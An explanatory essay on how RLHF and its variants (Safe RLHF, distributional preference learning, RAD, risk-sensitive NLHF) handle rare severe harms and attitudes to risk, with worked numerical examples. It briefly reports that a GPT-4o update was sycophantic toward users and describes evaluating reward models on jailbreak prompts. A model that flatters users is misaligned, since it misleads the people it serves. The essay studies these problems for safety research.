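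Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these results, which also depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Cardinal DPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50% with a weaker penalty, but both fell to 34% with a stronger one. Cardinal DPO did better on the weighted measures at every setting, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

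### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model gives a disastrous response once in 10,000 times. If both responses in each pair come from this model, 25,000 comparisons contain about five disasters among 50,000 responses. When the model is compared with another, these failures can lower its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if every disaster loses a comparison that a normal response would have won. Over 25,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the win rate of two evenly matched models by about 0.3 percentage points. Reducing that variation to 0.01 points would take 25 million comparisons.

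Putting a price on a disastrous failure gives it more weight, but a sample may still contain too few failures to estimate their expected cost accurately. If annotators valued avoiding each failure at $10,000 and one occurred in every 10,000 responses, the expected cost would be $1 per response, far more than a $0.20 improvement in style. But a sample of 50,000 responses could easily contain three failures or eight, which would put the estimated cost at $0.60 or $1.60. If the failure occurred once in a million responses, there would be a 95% chance that the sample contained none for annotators to price.

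A developer can instead estimate the failure rate separately. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces a particular harmful behaviour. They can often calculate this from the model's own word probabilities, even when the probability is small and the query never produced the behaviour in testing. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

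Their method assumes that −ln p, where p is the probability for the riskiest query, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 20 for the riskiest query in 100 and 15 for the riskiest in 1,000, so both probabilities are below one in a million. The factor is then 0.75, and applying it twice more gives 8.4 for the riskiest query in 100,000, a probability of about one in 4,600.

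Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Their method also requires someone to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, and it estimates how often the behaviour happens, not how bad people think it is.

### Comparing groups of responses

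Some faults are common but hard to see in any single response. OpenAI describes how it missed sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, in a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Comparing groups of responses, or even whole models, is one way to detect such faults.

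A preference between whole models provides information that comparisons of responses lack. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat it as a constraint that the preferred model's average reward must be at least as high as the other's. If a developer prefers the model with the right dose and the clumsy letter, getting the dose right must matter at least as much as writing the letter well. This doesn't show how much more it matters, but comparisons with other models could narrow the range. The constraint still assumes that the developer cares only about average reward.

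Comparing groups of responses can also reveal which model has the higher average score when single comparisons favor the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) describes a case of this kind. Suppose one model scores 10 with probability 10% and 0.9 otherwise, while another always scores 1. The first has the higher average, 1.81, but loses 90% of single comparisons. If a judge compares group averages instead, the first model wins whenever its group contains at least one 10, which happens 52% of the time with groups of seven and 88% of the time with groups of 20.

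Zhang and colleagues prove that comparisons between large enough groups of responses always favour the policy with the higher average reward. The required group size grows with the square of the range of possible rewards, divided by the square of the smallest gap between averages. In a simulation with a top reward of 10, their algorithm settled on a worse policy with groups of two or four but found the best one with larger groups. The judge is a formula that always picks the group with the higher average, so the results don't show that people can do the same.

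The groups would have to be very large to catch rare failures. A group needs 69 responses to have a 50% chance of containing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, and about 6,900 for one that occurs once in 10,000. Below these sizes, most groups from the risky model contain no failure, so that model can still win most comparisons.

Comparing groups of responses is more practical for studying variety and bias. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of asking for a random digit. Nobody prefers 3 to 5, but people may prefer a model that produces all the digits equally often to one that usually produces 7. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 pairs of groups in which the group with an even spread of numbers was always the preferred one. On 80% of test prompts, the resulting model's output was more even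 than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

They also trained an image generator to show more varied people in different occupations. They measured variety by the chance that two randomly drawn images fall into different categories. For gender, this rose from 0.11 in the original model to 0.28 with ordinary DPO and 0.35 with groups of six.

In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) found a similar bias in another image generator, which produced only six women in 100 images of a doctor and none in 100 images of an engineer. They could find hardly any balanced groups to use as winners, so they created some with prompts such as "female engineer". Training on these groups reduced the bias with little effect on image quality.

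In both studies, the researchers largely built the winning groups to match a target they had already chosen. The experiments show that a model can learn from such labels, but they don't show that comparisons would reveal what distribution people want. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label groups of ordinary chatbot responses, groups had almost no advantage over single responses. Groups did help when the researchers assumed that a larger model's responses were always better and labeled them that way, because averaging over a group reduces the errors in that assumption.

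Wang and colleagues' method scores a group by averaging its members' scores. A group with equal numbers of 3s and 5s scores exactly halfway between a group of 3s and a group of 5s, so it can never beat both. This means the method can correct a model that outputs 7 too often, but it can't represent a general preference for variety or an aversion to rare, very bad outcomes.

A score for the whole group can avoid this limit. *Poly-EPO*, published in 2026, uses set reinforcement learning, in which all the responses in a group share one reward that need not be an average. Suppose we draw two responses independently and score the pair by the utility of the worse one. The score reaches a given level only if both responses do, so the expected score weights each increase in utility by the square of the probability that a single response reaches that level. This is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility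 with r(p) = p². A reward for pairs can therefore express an attitude to risk that no reward for single responses can.

Comparing groups still shows only which group is better, not by how much. If all the responses in a group answer the same prompt, the comparison also can't show whether getting a dose right matters more than writing a better letter. To show that, each group would have to include responses to both prompts, as in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment.

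People must also be able to judge groups of responses. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), human raters compared groups of three responses only for diversity and rated the quality of each response separately. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models and found that they already try to judge distributions. The interviewees care about typical responses, spread and rare outliers, but usually look at only five to ten outputs because reading more is overwhelming.

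Reif and colleagues then tested whether a graph that merges similar outputs works better than a plain list. The graph improved accuracy by 12 percentage points when people judged which of two groups was more diverse. But when people answered detailed questions about differences between two groups of 20 outputs, accuracy was 10 points higher with the list. Both tasks had correct answers, so they measured whether people could see what was in the groups, not which group they preferred. That ability depended on the display. A group of 20 also has only a 0.2% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

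## Can training against the worst outcomes restore the missing information?

Training against the worst outcomes gives bad scores more weight, but the scores still come from a model fitted to human judgements. If a score doesn't reflect how severe a harm is, giving it more weight cannot add that information. The methods below improve some measures of safety, and one also collects labels containing information that comparisons lack.

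### How a limit on average cost can miss rare harms

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated two judgements that RLHF usually merges. Annotators ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model r on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model c on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A higher value of c means more harm, and zero is the boundary between safe and harmful.

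The original aim was to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Nobody can check every response a language model might give, so Dai and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the average:

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. During training, each response's cost counts against its reward with a weight λ. The weight rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

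This works well against common harms. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an older open model, for three rounds and reduced the share of test responses that annotators flagged as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. But a policy with rare severe harms can still meet the limit. If 99% of its responses have a cost of −1 and the other 1% have a cost of 90, the average is −0.09 and the policy passes. A policy whose responses all have a cost of 0.1 fails, although none of them does much damage.

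Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation", because very safe responses offset harmful ones in the average. They found a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training against the average did not make it safer. Their remedy replaces each response's cost c with max(c, 0), so that extra safety in one response cannot offset harm in another. The number of unsafe responses then fell.

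If the average of max(c, 0) is exactly zero, the policy never gives a harmful response. In practice, training uses a finite weight λ and maximises the average of r − λ·max(c, 0), which is one number per response. Using max(c, 0) stops harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones, but training still averages over responses, so a cost of 90 in 1% of them counts the same as a cost of 0.9 in all of them.

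### Predicting a spread of scores for each response

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the disagreement that a pooled reward model hides. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In its example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

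An ordinary reward model gives a response one score. Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives it a distribution of scores, which should reflect how the score varies with the hidden context. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and another puts probabilities on ten evenly spaced scores. To predict a comparison, the model calculates how often a score drawn from one response's distribution would exceed a score drawn independently from the other's. For the normal version this is

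P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the distributions that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

A wide spread in a response's scores brings its win rates closer to 50%. If response a's mean is 1 higher than its rival's and both standard deviations are 1, a wins 76% of the time. If σ_a is 3 instead, it wins 62%. The model can therefore infer a wide spread when a response has unusually mixed results against both good and bad rivals. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low quantile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that a response falls below in only 1% of contexts.

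They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves were so different that a reward model could infer the criterion from them, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting data and gave it 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

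| Reward model | Criterion in training | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-score DPL, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score DPL, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

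With ten scores, switching from the mean to the low quantile cut the number of mistaken pairs from 60 to 25 without reducing helpfulness. This worked because a harmful answer to a jailbreak is often helpful in the narrow sense, so it scores well on one criterion and badly on the other. Its scores are therefore widely spread, and its low quantile is poor.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the new scores only on existing responses and did not train a chatbot on them. The spread that DPL finds also reflects only disagreement about rankings. Two annotators might rank every response identically, although one would score them all between 0 and 3 and the other between 7 and 10. Their comparisons would always agree, so DPL would find almost no spread despite the gap between their scores.

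It also can't measure how bad the worst case is, because a mild objection and a severe one can produce the same comparisons, as in the earlier example of two populations with equal win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL recovers the true distribution.

A chatbot trained on the low quantile would still maximise an average, because each response would get one cautious score and training would average those scores over all the responses the chatbot gives. The training would therefore be cautious about disagreement over a response, but not about a policy that occasionally gives a terrible one.

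### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu and colleagues apply the caution to the policy's output. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the costs of the policy in training with those of a reference model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning. It works in four steps:

1. Draw responses from both models to a batch of prompts and score them with the cost model.
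2. Pool each model's costs over all prompts and sort them, so that Q(0.9) is the cost that 90% of its responses do not exceed.
3. Compare the two sorted lists position by position and add up the improvements:

 G = ∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq.

4. Train the policy for reward, with a penalty that grows while G is below a target, which was 10 in the experiments.

The weights w(q) set the attitude to risk. Equal weights count every position the same, while CVaR weights count only the worst tenth of responses. Smoothing G lets ordinary gradient methods increase it.

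Despite the method's name, a high G doesn't guarantee dominance. Dominance requires the new policy to be no worse at any position, but G counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose the reference model's costs are 20 throughout its worst tenth of responses, while the new policy's are 0 in the milder half of its worst tenth and 30 in the other half. With CVaR weights, G is ½ × 20 = 10, so the new policy meets the target even though its worst 5% of responses are more harmful than the reference model's.

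With equal weights, any policy that lowers the average cost by 10 has a G of at least 10. The constraint therefore accepts every policy that the matching limit on average cost would accept, and some others. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, which they expect to happen as training proceeds.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on preference data from the BeaverTails dataset. The next table gives the share of responses that the trained cost model scored as safe, followed by results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each version's HarmBench response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

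| Weights | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 22.2 ± 15.0% | 39.8 ± 8.4% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97 ± 0% | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 46.5 ± 2.1% | 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 37.0 ± 12.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% |
| Power | 96 ± 1% | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 20.7 ± 2.7% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 52.2 ± 7.0% | 19.9 ± 2.2% |
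| Wang (from insurance) | 96 ± 0% | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 49.7 ± 7.4% | 25.5 ± 8.1% |
| Mostly one quantile | 88 ± 10% | 39.6 ± 10.6% | 28.6 ± 16.8% | 31.8 ± 9.7% |

On BeaverTails, 55% of the model's responses were safe before reinforcement learning, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version more than halved Safe RLHF's share of unsafe responses, from 7% to 3%, while the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. This suggests that the gain comes from emphasising the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. However, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and its responses were less helpful according to the reward model.

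The same cost model had guided the training, so HarmBench is the more independent test. There, the CVaR version's lead of 28.6% to 24.9% is well within the variation between runs. The power weights lead more clearly, 30.4% to 20.7%. RAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, which may explain part of any difference. These HarmBench results only count which response was less harmful, so they don't show whether the worst responses became less severe.

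### Putting a risk measure into NLHF

NLHF trains a policy to win comparisons, and it scores each response by its average chance of beating a response drawn from the opponent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces that average with a risk measure. Suppose response X has a 60% chance of beating anything the opponent might say. Response Y always beats half of the opponent's responses but has a 20% chance against the rest, so its average is also 60%. NLHF scores X and Y equally. CVaR over the half of the opponent's responses that each does worst against is 0.6 for X and 0.2 for Y, so training favours X.

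Ordinary NLHF can use a single model as its own opponent because one side's gain is always the other's loss. This is no longer true with a risk measure, because the same gamble can score badly for both sides. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single model is still enough if adding a constant to every result adds the same constant to the risk measure, as it does for CVaR. Their guarantee of fast convergence also requires a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model.

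The test used a dataset with three levels of harm. A language model judged which response was better, and a cost model judged which was safer. A policy won only if its response was judged both better and safer. The opponents were five versions of the starting model, each with a different amount of randomness, and three small models from other families. For each set of 100 prompts, the table shows the average win rate on the worst 12.5%. "Conflict" prompts are those where the more helpful response was the less safe one. Entropic risk gives bad results exponentially more weight, and a higher τ makes it more cautious.

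| Training objective | Random prompts | Conflict | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 ± 12.3% | 33.8 ± 9.7% | 57.2 ± 5.7% | 50.8 ± 7.0% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1% | 37.2 ± 8.9% | 56.5 ± 5.6% | 49.4 ± 8.1% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6% | 34.2 ± 9.0% | 56.8 ± 5.4% | 48.6 ± 8.7% |
| Entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5% | 37.1 ± 8.6% | 54.8 ± 6.3% | 48.8 ± 6.3% |
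| Entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5% | 40.3 ± 8.9% | 60.9 ± 4.8% | 53.6 ± 7.1% |

Horwitz and colleagues call the empirical results "unambiguous", which is too strong. Only the last version beats the baseline on all four sets. Both CVaR versions do slightly worse than the baseline on the prompts with the most severe harms, where caution should matter most. Each figure is based on about a dozen prompts, and the ranges overlap. The baseline also appears to have used one opponent response at a time, while a risk measure needs several, so a larger sample may explain some of the gain.

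Even a clear improvement in win rates wouldn't restore information about severity, because a lost comparison still counts the same whether the error was minor or fatal. The risk measure also covers only the opponent's responses. The policy's own responses are still averaged, so a rare disaster barely lowers the policy's value.

### Costs on different prompts need a common zero

RAD pools costs from different prompts, which assumes that a cost of 3 is equally bad on all of them. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt can't establish this, because adding a constant to every cost on that prompt doesn't change the difference in cost between the responses.

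Policy P has a loss of 2 on each of two equally likely prompts, while policy Q has losses of 0 and 3. P has the higher average loss (2 against 1.5), but Q has the higher worst-case loss (3 against 2). Adding 5 to every loss on the first prompt gives P losses of 7 and 2, and Q losses of 5 and 3. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same comparisons as before. Both averages rise by 2.5, so P's is still higher by 0.5, but P now also has the higher worst-case loss (7 against 5).

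Dominance also depends on the constant. With the original costs, neither policy dominates the other. If we add 1 instead of 5, P's costs are 3 and 2, and Q's are 1 and 3. Q then dominates P because its lower cost is 1 compared with P's 2, and their higher costs are both 3.

These constants don't affect a ranking by averages, so measuring the tail takes more information from the data than measuring an average. A cost model trained only on comparisons within prompts will still assign each prompt some constant, but nothing in its training makes that constant correct. For example, it might give a high cost to every answer that mentions drugs, and those answers would then fill the worst tenth whether or not they were harmful.

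### What absolute safety labels add

Safe RLHF's labels are a partial solution. For a pair in which annotators ranked y as more harmful than y′, the cost model's loss is

−ln σ(c(y) − c(y′)) − ln σ(s·c(y)) − ln σ(s′·c(y′)),

where σ is the logistic function, and s and s′ are +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. As Dai and colleagues explain, the last two terms are equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary borderline response that has a cost of zero. Every prompt has such a borderline response, so all prompts share a zero.

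The responses determine how precisely the labels fix a prompt's constant. If two responses' costs differ by 2 and annotators label one safe and the other harmful, the harmful one's cost must be between 0 and 2. If they label every response harmful, the costs only have to be positive. The labels would then fit costs of 3 and 3 for P and 1 and 4 for Q, but also 8 and 3 for P and 6 and 4 for Q. These are the two cases from the previous example with 1 added to every cost, so the labels still don't determine which policy has the worse worst case.

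If many people label each response, the share who choose "harmful" adds information about how much they agree. The penalty that best fits the labels alone is the log-odds of a "harmful" label, which is 2.9 if 95% of annotators choose it and 6.9 if 99.9% do. An insult that everybody recognises can therefore get a higher penalty than a wrong dose that only a pharmacist would notice.

The labels are also noisy. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed about safety 66.53% of the time. The cost models gave the correct sign to 95.62% of test responses in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third. An error rate of about 15% is a problem for a method that tries to control the worst few per cent of cases.

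*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels. Six responses to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six labels, and comparing two harmless responses still raises the cost of the slightly less safe one, perhaps above zero. But each comparison in Dai and colleagues' formula includes both responses' labels, so each label counts five times, and the formula has 30 label terms and 15 comparison terms.

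That is enough to keep the cost of safe responses from going above zero in a model that can give any response any cost. If the safe response with the highest cost were above zero, each comparison it appeared in would push its cost up with a gradient of at most ½, while each copy of its label would push it down with a gradient of more than ½. The exception is a response that annotators labelled safe but ranked as more harmful than one they labelled harmful. A real network shares parameters between responses, so it can still give safe responses a cost above zero. Pandit and colleagues show an example in which a novelist asked about picking a lock. The response advised calling a locksmith or waiting, but Safe RLHF's cost model scored it as unsafe, apparently because of the keywords.

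Pandit and colleagues instead use a classifier trained only on safe and harmful labels, with scores from 0 to 1. It agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time, and people preferred the resulting chatbot in about 60% of comparisons. A classifier gives all prompts the same zero point, but it also caps every harm score at 1, so a tail measure applied to its scores treats a rude joke and a lethal recipe the same if the classifier is equally confident that both are harmful. However, when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw scores as costs, the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss.

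It is unclear whether RAD's cost model used any labels. Chittepu and colleagues report following Safe RLHF's procedure, but the loss they give is the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which does not use them. An earlier paper by some of the same authors, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), left out Safe RLHF's additional loss terms and still treated a cost of zero as the threshold for harm. If RAD's cost model was trained the same way, the 97% and 93% figures are shares of responses below a threshold that was not set using labels.

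### Which measures survive a change of scale

Even with a common zero, the size of a cost may not match the severity of the harm, because it reflects how consistently annotators choose and label. A developer can safely assume only that a higher cost means a worse harm. A measure that relies only on this assumption must lead to the same conclusion after any order-preserving rescaling applied to all costs.

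Averages fail this test for the same reason that Maya and Tom could rank the outcomes alike and still choose different lotteries. CVaR also fails, because it is an average over the tail. If the worst tenth of one policy's responses all have a loss of 4, and the worst tenth of another's are split equally between losses of 1 and 6, the second policy has the lower CVaR, 3.5 against 4. Squaring every loss keeps the responses in the same order, but the second policy then has the higher CVaR, 18.5 against 16.

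Rescaling costs without changing their order leaves comparisons of quantiles and dominance unchanged, because each response keeps its position and a higher cost remains higher. But RAD actually uses a sum, G, that adds the sizes of the gaps and compares them with a target of 10, so rescaling can change its result.

| Comparison of two policies by | Survives a common rescaling? | Survives a constant added on one prompt? |
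|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | Yes |
| CVaR of pooled costs | No | No |
| A quantile of pooled costs | Yes | No |
| Dominance of pooled costs | Yes | No |
| RAD's sum of improvements, G | No | No |
| Dominance on every prompt separately | Yes | Yes |

Only the last comparison works with just a ranking of the responses to each prompt. It is also the hardest to satisfy, because a single prompt on which neither policy dominates leaves the comparison undecided. A developer would need many responses per prompt to check it, while RAD drew two per prompt in training.

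### Four sources of spread

"The worst outcomes" can mean the worst across different kinds of variation. People disagree about a response, some prompts are more dangerous than others, the same prompt can produce different responses, and the same response can have different consequences. A method that trains against the worst cases of one kind may average over the others.

| Method | Annotators | Prompts | Sampled responses | Real consequences |
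|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Averages | Averages | Averages | Not measured |
| DPL with a low quantile | Cautious | Averages | Averages | Not measured |
| RAD with tail weights | Averages | Cautious | Cautious | Not measured |
| Risk-sensitive NLHF | Averages | Averages | Averages | Not measured |

The version of risk-sensitive NLHF that Horwitz and colleagues mainly tested applies a risk measure to the opponent's responses, which are not among the four. Their general framework also allows a risk measure over prompts, sampled responses or groups of annotators. They show that a risk measure over prompts or sampled responses changes only the course of training, not the policy that ideal training would reach. A risk measure over groups does change that policy. In their tests, a version that gave more weight to the prompts with the worst harms did a few points worse than the versions that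 applied the risk measure to the opponent's responses.

RAD treats prompts and sampled responses as one pool, so variation from one can hide variation from the other. If a tenth of prompts are malicious and the cost model gives every answer to them a higher cost than any answer about medicines, CVaR over the worst tenth excludes medical questions. A chatbot could then start recommending dangerous doses more often without changing the measure. Calculating CVaR separately for medical prompts would reveal the change, but someone would have to think of that category first.

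Rare failures remain hard to train against even when they fall in the tail. CVaR over the worst tenth gives a one-in-10,000 failure ten times the weight it has in the average, but training can respond to it only if it appears in a batch.

None of these methods has data on what happens after the response. One answer to a question about a medicine might give every reader a mild headache, while another kills one reader in 10,000 and harms nobody else. The cost model gives each answer a single number. If a policy always gives the second answer, its cost on that prompt never varies, so the average, the CVaR and every quantile are equal. Any caution about the death must already be in the judgement of the annotator, who read the answer without knowing the odds.

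## Could people compare risky options directly?

An annotator who reads one answer from each chatbot doesn't learn how likely each one is to give a good or bad answer. A developer could state these odds and ask people to choose between assistant A, which is always mediocre, and assistant B, which is disastrous 1% of the time. Such choices reveal something about people's attitudes to risk that comparisons of sure outcomes don't, but how useful this information is depends on how well people handle stated odds.

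### A robot among pedestrians

Tung and colleagues used such comparisons in the robot simulation mentioned earlier, which was set in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because pedestrians do not always react the same way, the researchers simulated each action 50 times per scene. They recorded how close the robot came to anyone, how far pedestrians had to deviate, the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path and any collisions. These 50 results formed the action's lottery, and a synthetic user compared the lotteries of two actions.

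One type of user followed expected utility. Two other types followed cumulative prospect theory, one with settings that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people and one with stronger distortions. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the user's values and distortions together. The researchers measured regret, which is the value a user loses when the learned model picks the action in a new scene.

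The simpler learner, which assumed expected utility, did worse when users followed prospect theory because it treated their attitudes to risk as part of their values. With parameters estimated from people, a 2% chance of a loss has a weight of about 8%, and a 50% chance has a weight of about 46%. The simpler learner can fit a user's caution about the 2% chance only by rating a collision about four times as bad as the user does, which makes it too cautious about the 50% chance. When users did follow expected utility, the simpler learner had lower regret because the other learner had to estimate extra parameters that didn't help.

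The study had no human subjects. Its simulated prospect-theory users chose by the same formula that the matching learner assumed, so the study shows how much a wrong assumption hurts learning but not which assumption accurately describes people.

People can't weigh a rare failure that the description of an option leaves out. In the simulation, the smallest risk that 50 runs can show is 2%, and a collision that happens once in 1,000 runs is missing from 95% of sets of 50 runs.

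### How people respond to stated odds

Prospect theory's weights summarise the common finding that people treat small stated probabilities as larger than they are. People's answers also depend on the wording of the question. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people show strong loss aversion when asked to give up a sure option for a risky one. "Would you replace assistant A with assistant B?" may therefore get a different answer from "Would you choose A or B?"

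Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that people become more cautious as the stakes rise, especially when the payoffs are real. An annotator who compares descriptions of two chatbots won't suffer the effects of a wrong dose. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results.

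People also respond differently to risks they have experienced than to risks they have read about. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned the odds by sampling tended to give rare events too little weight, the opposite of what happens with stated odds. This is partly because small samples often miss rare events. If 1% of assistant B's answers are disastrous, someone who asks it 20 questions has an 82% chance of never seeing one. The same person might therefore reject B after reading about the risk and recommend it after a week of use. If the 1% figure is accurate, the description is the better basis for a choice, but the reader may still give the risk too much weight.

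### Copying people's choices or correcting them

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, so its developer sets or limits its attitude to risk, much as a pension provider offers a few investment plans, none entirely in shares. There are also compromises, such as copying the user's attitude within limits.

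Correcting people's choices requires knowing which ones are wrong. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a Global Priorities Institute seminar abstract, that people's attitudes to small and large gambles tend to be inconsistent. Expected utility theory rules out the combination but doesn't determine which attitude should change. By Rabin's theorem, for example, if a designer trusts people's refusal of a small bet at every level of wealth, the system must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion. If the designer instead trusts people's acceptance of the large bet, the system may have to accept the small one.

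Some violations of expected utility could come from misreading the odds. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains the Allais choices by supposing that people think of probabilities in coarse words. Suppose someone calls every chance between zero and 20% "unlikely" and treats it as 10%. In the first Allais pair, the 1% chance of nothing then looks as large as the 10% chance of $5 million, so they take the sure million unless $5 million is worth more than twice as much to them. In the second pair, 10% and 11% look the same, so they choose the $5 million gamble. They make the usual Allais choices while maximising expected utility with the wrong probabilities.

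A developer could test this explanation by showing the same lotteries as 100 numbered tickets. If the pattern disappears, misreading probably caused it. If people keep their choices after they see the tickets and hear the argument that the first 89 make no difference, the choices look more like the considered concern for guarantees that Buchak defends. Hearing only that argument may push people towards one answer, so a fair test would also give them the opposing argument.

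Random error is another possible cause, and group percentages alone can't rule it out. Suppose 60% of people prefer a safer lottery to a riskier one by 4 units of utility, 40% prefer the riskier one by 10, and everyone makes Bradley–Terry errors. About 59% then choose the safer lottery. Dividing every chance of winning by four also divides these utility differences by four, and the share falls to 47%. Most people now choose the riskier lottery, the same shift as in the choices over $3,000 and $4,000, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy independence. The example relies on asymmetric preferences, with the minority's stronger than the majority's. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) cautions that a symmetric spread of preferences is a less appealing assumption when errors act on expected utilities. To separate errors from real violations, researchers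 need both choices from the same person, preferably more than once.

An answer that changes with irrelevant wording is poor evidence of a person's values. A consistent answer doesn't prove that the person holds a value either, because people can make the same mistake every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and that developers should find out which kind they have before combining the annotations.

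If prospect theory fits a user's choices, it gives the developer separate estimates of the user's values, loss aversion and distortion of probabilities. The developer still has to decide whether to copy or correct each one. They could, for example, keep the loss aversion, which many people would defend on reflection, and remove the distortion that makes a 2% chance count as 8%.

### What richer questions reveal about a population

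Developers can also learn more by asking each annotator for slightly more than one choice. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies annotators whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, but not to find how much people differ.

To see why, imagine two populations. In the first, half the people want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about politeness. In the second, half like politeness, half dislike it, and nobody cares about detail. Ask both populations two questions:

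1. Is a detailed, polite answer better than a brief, blunt one?
2. Is a detailed, blunt answer better than a brief, polite one?

Both populations split evenly on each question. But in the first population, everyone who picks the detailed answer on one question also picks it on the other. In the second, everyone who picks it on one question rejects it on the other. The populations look identical unless the same people answer both questions.

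Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, or one comparison with a grade such as "strongly" or "weakly", identify the whole distribution of weights. The distribution matters to anyone who cares about inequality. For example, Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first higher.

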